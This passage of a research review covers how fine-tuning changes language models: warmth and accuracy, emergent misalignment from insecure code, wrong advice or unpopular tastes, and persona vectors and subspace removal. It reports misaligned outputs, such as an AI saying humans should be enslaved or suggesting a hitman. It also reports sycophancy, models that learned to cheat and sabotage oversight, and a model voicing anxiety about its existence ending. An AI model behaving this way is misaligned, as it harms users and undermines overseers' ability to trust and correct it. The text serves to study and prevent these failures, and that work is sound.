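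The most important check was a cold control, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with direct, concise and emotionally neutral answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, significantly so in 79% of the conditions. As with the twins trained on opposite political answers, the content of the rewrites is therefore the likely cause of the warm models' extra errors. The comparison is imperfect, because cold and warm answers may differ in more than warmth. GPT-4o also needed a lower learning rate for the cold training, so it may have changed less.

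### Whether warmth or the retraining causes the errors

The cold control did not include Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, so it can't show whether smaller models lose accuracy from any retraining on chat data. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this by training three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on warm rewrites of ChatGPT's answers and, as a control, on the original answers with no added tone. They used a larger rebuild of the ShareGPT dataset, with 15,870 conversations. The table gives the change from each model's score before this training, in percentage points, first for the original answers and then for the warm ones.

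| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

Training without any added tone did as much damage as warm training. Averaged over the three factual tests and the three models, the warm versions scored less than half a point higher than the versions trained without added tone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differ from the test tasks. The ShareGPT conversations are long, while most of the tests consist of single questions.

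This is good evidence that a small model can lose accuracy without becoming warmer, but it doesn't settle what happened in the larger models. Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little change on a multiple-choice test, but the errors they reported were in free-text answers. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could detect only a small increase, because the untrained models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time.

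Experiments with prompts support the idea that warmth has an effect separate from that of retraining, because prompts don't change the model's weights. Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training, but when users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points on Qwen-32B and 12 on Llama-70B. When Shi and colleagues gave the same kind of instruction to GPT-4o-mini, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. The effect depends on the model and the task. On Llama-3.1-8B, the warmth prompt halved the medical reasoning score but raised the school mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt encouraged the model to work through its answer.

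Shi and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of tasks as their tests. Models trained on warm answers to these examples lost at most 3 points on the three factual tests. That suggests a developer can teach warmth without a large loss of accuracy, although practice on similar questions may have hidden some of the loss. The warm models' scores fell further on a test of honesty under pressure, which measures whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when the prompt gives it a reason to. They dropped by 23 points on Llama, 9 on Qwen and 13 on DeepSeek. Other copies learned a tone suited to each task, such as a firm one for users who want agreement. Their scores on the same honesty test fell by 8 points on Llama and 6 on DeepSeek, but rose by 20 on Qwen.

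The two studies also disagree about emotion. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to their questions and found no general sign that warm training made models more sensitive to them. The largest drop in medical reasoning, from 43% to 29%, occurred in Llama without warm training, which sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

Warmth itself therefore probably does some harm, most visibly when a user says something false, but less than a comparison with the original model suggests. A developer who makes a small model friendlier needs a control trained without the friendly tone to find out how much of any loss the tone caused.

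### Rewarding expressions of feeling

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained models to express feelings of their own, whereas warm answers pay attention to the user's feelings. They wrote 100 questions in ten categories, such as independence and fear of death. One question is whether the model wants to continue existing. They used 90 questions for training and kept 10 for testing.

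The questions came without model answers, because the training was a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question, the model wrote four answers. A copy of the model without the new training then rated how strongly each answer suggested inner experience, from 0 to 10. In the standard form of the method, the score that guides training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

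where *r*ᵢ is the rating of answer *i*, and *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for that question. If the four answers receive 2, 4, 7 and 7, the mean is 5, so training makes answers like the last two more probable and answers like the first two less so.

For each model, the researchers also trained a twin with the sign of the reward reversed, which made the twin more machine-like. Further training of any kind tends to lower a model's test scores, and comparing twins should cancel out most of that loss. The researchers trained five small models in both directions, with five random seeds for each, making 50 runs in total. The training also worked on questions outside the 90 used for training. When asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end, one copy of Qwen3-4B replied that it did, while its twin replied that it had no emotions or sense of self.

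The effects on other behaviour were small. The table shows the human-like model's score minus its twin's, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the five seeds.

| Model | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Correct answers in the sycophancy test | Answers changed after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.89 ± 0.07 | +0.78 ± 0.51 | −0.38 ± 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 ± 0.04 | +0.21 ± 0.24 | −0.29 ± 0.45 |
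| Qwen3-8B | −0.56 ± 0.12 | +0.45 ± 0.21 | +0.25 ± 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.40 ± 0.15 | +0.28 ± 0.22 | +1.58 ± 1.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.87 ± 0.17 | +1.57 ± 0.43 | +2.92 ± 0.65 |

Truthfulness was lower in every human-like model, and by much more than the variation between seeds. Ishikawa and colleagues interpret the second column as greater resistance to sycophancy, but the evidence for this is weaker. For Qwen3-4B the difference is smaller than its standard deviation. The score also pools four versions of each question, and only two of them push the model towards a mistake. In the other two, the user either offers no opinion or favours the right answer. The human-like models also gave an explicit answer more often, by 0.3 to 2.0 points, and a model that hedges less will get more answers right on a test that searches for exact phrases. This could explain the improvement without any added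 resistance to users.

Results on a test of social bias fit that explanation. All five human-like models did worse than their twins on questions that gave too little information to choose between two people, and at least slightly better on questions that gave enough.

Under direct pushback, Llama and Gemma changed their answers more often than their twins did, while the three Qwen models showed no clear difference from theirs. The measure counts switches from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so a higher figure is not necessarily worse.

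A developer can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment. It shows that 90 questions are enough to change how a small model talks about itself, and that such a change need not do much damage to its other behaviour. Because the experiment compares the two fine-tuned models only with each other, it does not show whether the human-like model became less truthful than the original or the machine-like model became more truthful.

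### OpenAI's creature metaphors

A trained manner can also spread in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. This happened during reinforcement learning at production scale, so it is evidence about how a manner spreads, but not about what a small fine-tune on a few hundred examples can do.

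After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt asked for playful language and a mentor who doesn't take himself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

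The prompt alone did not explain this. During training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward unintentionally tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it.

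A habit can grow by a similar proportion with and without the prompt and still appear at very different rates. If mentions per thousand answers rose from 10 to 30 with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it (invented numbers), both would have tripled, but few users of the ordinary assistant would notice. The prompt strongly affected how often the habit appeared, but it did not confine the training's effect to the conversations where the reward applied.

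OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop made the spread worse. Developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a habit that the reward has made common can enter later training data. OpenAI searched the training data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had retired the personality in March and removed the reward, but it started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

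OpenAI does not report a training run without the reward, so the evidence for transfer is the parallel rise in the two sets of samples. The habit is also one of vocabulary, and OpenAI does not report that views or accuracy changed with it. The case is valuable because a word is easy to count. A slight increase in flattery could spread in the same way and be much harder to detect.

### Insecure code and hostile conversation

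Harmful training examples can produce a larger change. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends the original work on emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers included no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

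The model also gave harmful answers in conversation. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AI systems are superior to humans and should enslave them. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, while fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 showed very little of the effect. The researchers selected these questions, so the rates are not estimates of how often such a model would give a harmful answer in everyday use.

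Three controls help to identify the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not show similar misalignment, so programming data alone was not responsible.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but were not hostile in ordinary conversation. The insecure-code models did the reverse, and mostly continued to refuse explicitly harmful requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes.

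The most instructive control is the educational one, which changed only the requests and kept the answers, the only part that the loss covers, identical to those in the harmful set. In the harmful set, the assistant secretly gives the user something dangerous, whereas in the educational set it does what the user wants. Betley and colleagues infer that the intention implied by the examples matters as well as their content. A person who plants security flaws in other people's programs might well be hostile in other ways, unlike a teacher who writes flawed code for a lesson.

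When a developer is shaping a stance, a reviewer therefore can't judge an answer without its prompt. A blunt reply suggests a different kind of speaker when the user asked for blunt criticism than when the user asked for comfort. This applies the result by analogy, since the researchers trained on code and did not vary the tone of any conversation.

Betley and colleagues also produced the effect without code. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed that instruction from the resulting 14,927 examples. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A model trained on these examples gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions resembled the training prompts. Models trained on numbers that GPT-4o produced with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, gave almost no misaligned answers.

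The effect also doesn't depend on a model's earlier training as an assistant. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without that training became misaligned too, at a higher rate than the assistant version. It answered everything in code, so the researchers had to present their questions as part of a programming task. This made hostile answers hard to tell from ordinary insecure code, and the researchers advise caution about the exact rates.

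*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task could make a model broadly misaligned. It also finds that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient.

### Wrong advice in ordinary conversation

Bad-advice datasets are closer to conversational stance than code datasets are, because their examples are ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant. Turner and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced three such datasets, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In one example, a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the assistant recommends vinegar. The paper reports that fine-tuning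 on these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and that the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a more systematic comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Every question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. They tested the models on 44 prompts from the earlier work, using a stricter definition of misalignment that required an intention to harm or control people, or the promotion of something illegal or unethical, and did not count a wish for more power alone.

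Training on wrong answers in any of the fields led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The rates were similar across fields, so the effect does not depend on an emotionally charged subject such as health. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of this work, gives an example in which a user asks for ten quick ways to make money. The original model suggests freelance work and selling valuables. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model gives a list that begins with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

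Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. Models trained on them gave more absurd replies, which the judge classed as incoherent, so the scoring may account for some of the difference. The result still matters for reviewing training data, because the plausible answers were at least as damaging as those a reviewer would reject at once.

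Supervised training on bad answers might teach a model to imitate the writer who produced them. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, which supplies only a score for each answer. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, with a judge that rewarded incorrect advice or insecure code. It also became broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the model must already have had some broad pattern of bad behaviour for the reward to strengthen. Its reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

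Not all bad behaviour spreads so widely. A model trained in a setting where it could cheat on real programming tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Training on wrong answers written by people had a weaker effect than training on synthetic ones. It led to broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the high rates in this research come from datasets that a language model wrote for the purpose, with thousands of examples that all have the same kind of flaw. A company's own records are likely to be less uniform.

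These datasets contain false statements and also show an assistant that does not care what happens to the user. Either could affect unrelated behaviour, so a developer would want to separate them. The food-safety model became less willing to correct users after training on accurate answers in a wellness tone, which suggests that false statements are not necessary for this kind of change.

### Unpopular tastes

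*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) uses training examples that contain no false statements or harmful content. In each example, a user asks an open-ended question about music, architecture or another matter of taste, and the assistant names something that most people dislike. Of the emergent misalignment experiments described here, this is the closest to shaping a stance, since the examples teach only what the model favours.

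Woodruff asked models that were already misaligned about their tastes, and found that they tended to prefer unpopular things and were more willing than ordinary models to state a preference. This gave Woodruff the idea for a dataset of unpopular preferences. Woodruff selected some and had Claude generate more, without mentioning harm to the user. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original research. Qwen2.5-32B also showed the effect.

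Simply learning to state preferences might change a model's answers, as it may have done in Terry's experiment with sports teams. To test this, Woodruff trained a control model on popular preferences, stated just as forcefully in reply to the same kind of question. The control showed notably less misalignment than the model trained on unpopular preferences. Training on unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length, so an aggressive tone was not necessary.

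The 15.9% figure is not settled, because Gupta and colleagues measured a much lower rate for a model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Some evidence suggests that the aesthetic data and the bad advice affect a model in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the internal changes that the two datasets cause in a Qwen model and finds a similarity of 0.80, where 1 would mean the same direction. In another model, the similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was about zero, and the study links this difference to the format of the data.

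It is still uncertain what the model learns from unpopular tastes. It may take on the character of someone who enjoys causing offence, and so give offensive answers about politics or history too. A reader commenting on Woodruff's post proposes a simpler explanation, that the model has learned to give unpopular answers of any kind. Many harmful statements are unpopular, so both explanations predict high scores on the usual questions. The reader suggests asking about advice that is popular but arguably bad, such as following your passion when choosing a career. The model should reject this advice if it has learned to give unpopular answers, and recommend it if it has learned to give harmful ones.

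## What changes inside the model

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether a fine-tune has taught it a character or only a habit, so researchers have also examined and altered the activations inside fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) distinguishes two accounts of why a narrow fine-tune generalises beyond its examples. On the inference account, the examples serve as evidence of what kind of speaker the model is, and the model uses the resulting estimate in every conversation. On the accumulation account, training makes whatever changes reduce the loss on the examples. Some of these changes are to parts of the model that also affect other answers, so the generalisation is a by-product.

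Domingues and colleagues describe the question as contested. Researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training setups, so their results are hard to compare.

### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* is the fullest statement of the inference account. To predict text from novels, forums and speeches, a language model has to learn what different kinds of people would write. Anthropic calls the characters a model learns this way personas. A chat assistant's reply continues a dialogue in which one character is the Assistant. Training on conversations changes the model's estimate of what that character is like.

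According to the full version of *The persona selection model*, each training example gives more weight to personas that would have produced the answer and less to those that would not. Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$P(k \mid x, y) \propto P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

where *k* is a persona, *x* the prompt and *y* the training answer. As an invented example, suppose the model initially gives a probability of 2% to the Assistant being a market-friendly economist and 98% to its being an even-handed one. If each training answer is twice as likely to come from the market-friendly economist, ten answers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability rises to about 95%. None of the ten answers has to be extreme. The model's answers about prisons then change too, because a market-friendly economist tends to have particular views on prisons.

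This calculation depends on the prompt. If the user had asked for the market-friendly case, both economists would have been about equally likely to supply it, and the probabilities would hardly change. The inference account explains in the same way why insecure code caused little broad misalignment when the user had requested it. However, the formula is an idealisation, because fine-tuning makes many small changes to weights, and these need not reproduce the result of Bayes' rule.

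The account also makes predictions about conversational stance. If a developer trains a warm, personable assistant to deny having emotions, the model may learn that the Assistant hides things, because people would suspect that of a person who behaved this way. Training the model to say "I do not have a system prompt" when it has one should encourage lying more than training it to say that it can't disclose the prompt. The post reports no experiments that test these predictions.

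One experiment with harmless data supports the account. Betley and colleagues trained models to answer with archaic bird names, and GPT-4.1 then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the original researchers found the effect much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

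Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but not that it explains everything or that it will remain accurate as post-training grows. The full post also warns that the evidence from model internals may be biased. Features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, so researchers may overestimate the support for the theory.

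In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on answers that show a consistent character generalises further than training on answers that only contain errors. They use "latent variable" to mean an internal disposition that affects answers on every topic. They took questions about health, careers and car maintenance from Wang and colleagues' datasets and generated answers in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers, and trained baseline models on ordinary wrong advice.

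The models trained on the evil character became much more misaligned than the baselines, which showed almost no misalignment. They also kept their scores on a test of general knowledge, while training on wrong advice lowered scores. The evil answers are openly hostile and the wrong advice is not, which weakens the comparison. Training on wrong advice did produce broad misalignment in GPT-4o, so the near-zero baseline may reflect these two models or their training.

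The sycophancy result is more relevant to stance. Models trained on sycophantic answers in one field were also sycophantic in other fields, and they expressed their trained trait more strongly than the evil models expressed theirs. Su and colleagues found overlapping character-related patterns inside the models but, as Nadaf points out, did not alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changed. They do not claim that character is the only latent variable involved.

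### Breadth as a by-product of weight updates

The accumulation account does not need the model to estimate who is speaking. Let *M*(θ) measure how strongly a model with weights θ prefers a right-leaning answer to a question about prisons. After a small change *u* to the weights,

$$M(\theta + u) \approx M(\theta) + \nabla M(\theta)\cdot u$$

If *M* measures the model's preference in its answer about prisons, the gradient ∇*M* lists how sensitive that preference is to each weight. Training on economics answers changes the weights by *u* to reduce the loss on those answers, but if *u* has a component along ∇*M*, the answer about prisons changes too. The size of that change depends on how much the model's processing of the two topics overlaps.

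Nadaf summarises a version of this account proposed by Minegishi and colleagues. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features that often occur together in the pretraining text end up with similar directions. Strengthening one of these features partly strengthens the others. The general political neurons that Zhang, Yang and colleagues found would fit this explanation.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a related pattern in harmful fine-tunes. Training shifted the model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before training. This is a correlation, and a change in a shared estimate of the speaker could also produce it.

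The accounts may overlap, because a representation of the speaker could be one of the shared directions that training strengthens. But they make some different predictions. If the inference account is right, the shared structure should exist before the fine-tune and represent a kind of speaker. It should also respond to the intention an example implies, even when the answer stays the same. The accounts differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more topics.

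### How to find, read and add a persona direction

Testing these predictions requires measuring the model's persona from its internal activity. As a language model processes a token, each layer adds its output, number by number, to a list called the residual stream, which has 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction is a fixed pattern across these numbers, and a persona direction is one that tracks what kind of speaker the model is acting as.

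In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to find such a direction from a description of a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the steps, here with sycophancy as the trait:

1. Write one description of a sycophantic speaker and one of the opposite kind.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each description. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the description.
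3. Have a judge score the answers for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail either test.
4. At a chosen layer, average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each description.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is the persona vector

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Dividing *v* by its length gives a direction of length one, *v̂*. To read how far an activation *h* lies along it, the researcher calculates the dot product *h* · *v̂*. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction at each token as the model generates text:

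$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat v$$

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers in its residual stream, and its activations average (4, 3) for the sycophantic answers and (1, −1) for the opposite ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v̂* is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering with α = 1.5 moves it to (2.9, 2.2) and raises the reading to 3.5.

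Subtraction cancels what the two sets of answers have in common, such as their topics, but keeps every consistent difference. If the sycophantic answers are also longer and more effusive, the vector will partly reflect length and effusiveness. Steering is therefore a necessary check, because it shows whether the vector affects behaviour or is only correlated with it.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the method to evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to *The persona selection model*, the vectors caused the matching behaviour, and both prompts and training data could shift a model along them. For sycophancy, this is direct evidence that training on a stance can shift a model along a persona direction. Nadaf notes two limits that Chen, Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. When they used the vectors to monitor a model, the correlations they found came mostly from differences between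 types of prompt, and undesirable traits tended to change together. A higher reading for one trait therefore doesn't show exactly what the model learned from the data.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when such directions form, using saved copies of OLMo-3 7B from different points in its pretraining. They could extract useful directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions still steered the finished assistant. They included directions for impoliteness and sycophancy, so at least some directions for conversational manner exist long before any stance-shaping fine-tune. The direction for humour developed much later and remained weak. The researchers did not examine whether a narrow fine-tune uses these directions.

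Models also differ in which traits can be strengthened. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits, most of them harmless, in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They classed a trait as natural if the model already expressed it strongly, steerable if adding the vector increased it, and intractable if the method failed. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only seven in gpt-oss. Steering had the largest effects on traits the models do not show by default, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. A stance may therefore be easier to instil in one model than in another, although steering is not a direct test of what training can do.

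### OpenAI's "misaligned persona" feature

A researcher has to name a trait before making a persona vector for it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead looked for whatever had changed in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at once. The autoencoder learned its 2.1 million features from activations on pretraining text, so the harmful fine-tune did not create them.

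The researchers compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 whose activity had increased. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. They call the strongest the "toxic persona" feature, or the "misaligned persona" in OpenAI's summary. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

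Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers. OpenAI reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The feature's activity distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the usual test found any misaligned answers.

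Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns a range of personas in pretraining, including harmful ones. Strengthening a harmful persona makes wrong advice more probable, which reduces the training loss. That persona is also associated with other bad behaviour, which then appears outside the training examples. On this explanation, which draws on both accounts, the update happens because it reduces the loss, and its effects are broad because it strengthens a persona the model already represents.

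Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews, and their effects differ from those of the toxic persona. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement.

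Sarcasm and understatement are manners of speaking, so the result is somewhat relevant to ordinary stance. But the researchers selected all ten features for their effect on misalignment, so their search could not have found a feature for warmth or a market-friendly outlook unless it also caused harmful answers.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Training on harmful medical, legal or security answers increased the activity of features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It reduced the activity of features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

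The researchers chose about 30 promising features per model based on the features' descriptions, but steering with them caused misalignment for only about a fifth. How much a feature's activity had risen did not predict whether it would cause misalignment. In the three models where the researchers also steered with random features from the same pool, misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. A feature that becomes more active after training is therefore only a candidate cause until researchers test it by steering.

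Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on generated questions and answers with the same content did. The researchers attribute the difference to the structure of the answers or to machine-written phrasing. On the inference account, structure might matter because a story about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is one. The experiment does not separate the effect of structure from that of phrasing.

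Separately trained models can also rely on some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three copies of Qwen2.5-3B trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens, by how far each moved activations in a misaligned direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for every copy.

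The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. When they replaced random heads from the same layers instead, the rates were 34%, 55% and 43%. The test had only nine prompts, and all three copies started from the same model and were trained on similar kinds of advice. Shared heads are also compatible with either account, since under both, separate fine-tunes would use common parts of the model.

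### Removing a persona subspace during training

Most of these studies found their directions in models that were already misaligned. Nadaf extracted a direction from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it possible to test whether the later training depends on that direction.

The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then had it process that answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after one that described the writer as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in activations over it had to come from the prompt. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four main directions of difference in each field, which together span that field's persona subspace.

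The subspaces from the four fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008. The model therefore represents a reckless writer in a similar way in all four fields. About 82% of what the fields shared lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style, so the shared representation is mostly not stylistic.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrowly harmful advice while removing the subspace from the residual stream at three layers, every time the model processed text. If the columns of the matrix *U* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the projection is

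$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

The product *U*ᵀ*h* gives the activation's reading along each direction. Multiplying those readings by *U* turns them back into a pattern of activations, and subtracting that pattern from *h* sets every reading to zero. In the toy model, the activation (2, 1) had a reading of 2 along (0.6, 0.8), so the projection subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is zero.

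| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tune | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of equal dimension removed during training | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the untouched model, strongest coherent dose | 45.4% |
| Random vector of equal size added to the untouched model | No misalignment |

As Nadaf increased the dose in the untouched model, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%. At higher doses, too many answers became incoherent. So the subspace was enough to produce misalignment without any training. Misalignment also did not form when training could not use the subspace.

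Removing or adding random directions did not have these effects. These controls are imperfect, because a random subspace probably carries much less of the model's ordinary activity than the persona subspace does, and Nadaf did not test removing an equally active subspace. The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with being an assistant, but removing only the part that does not overlap still reduced misalignment to zero.

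The intervention also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tune was meant to teach. On the training topic, the model showed the bad behaviour at a rate of 0.902 without the intervention and zero with it. The model may have become unable to learn the role of a bad adviser, in which case the experiment did not separate the narrow lesson from its spread. A harmless fine-tune succeeded under the same projection, but Nadaf cautions that this is not independent evidence, because success was measured with the same alignment scores.

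Work by Drake and Eberstadt, which Nadaf summarises, suggests that the loss may be avoidable. When they removed a persona direction while training another model on insecure code, its misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and it still learned to write such code. Misalignment was 4.4% in their random control.

Timing also made a difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The behaviour may have other routes through the model once training has finished, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention. Applying the projection to the weight updates instead of the activations barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it.

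The inference account also predicts that the implied intention behind an answer matters, but Nadaf's evidence for this is much weaker. Using the gradient formula above, with *M* as the preference for misaligned answers, Nadaf measured the effect of the first training step on insecure code. The step pushed the model further towards misalignment when the request was ordinary than when it was educational, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both. A first step on harmless chat data pointed more directly towards misalignment than either. After full training, the educational models gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time and the insecure-code models 1.8% to 5.2%, the reverse of what the account predicts.

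Nadaf concludes that the model uses an existing representation of the author and also drifts more broadly, as it would under any fine-tuning. The removal and injection results support the first claim well for this model. They do not show that training selects the representation by inferring the author's intention, since an update could strengthen the same directions simply because that reduces the loss.

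All of these measurements come from one model of one size, trained with LoRA. The model had already received assistant training, so the measurements can't show whether the subspace formed in pretraining or later. The contrast was between reckless and cautious advice, so the evidence is about harmful personas. A similar test for ordinary stance would extract a market-friendly or left-leaning direction before training, then check whether removing it stopped training on economics answers from changing the model's views on crime.

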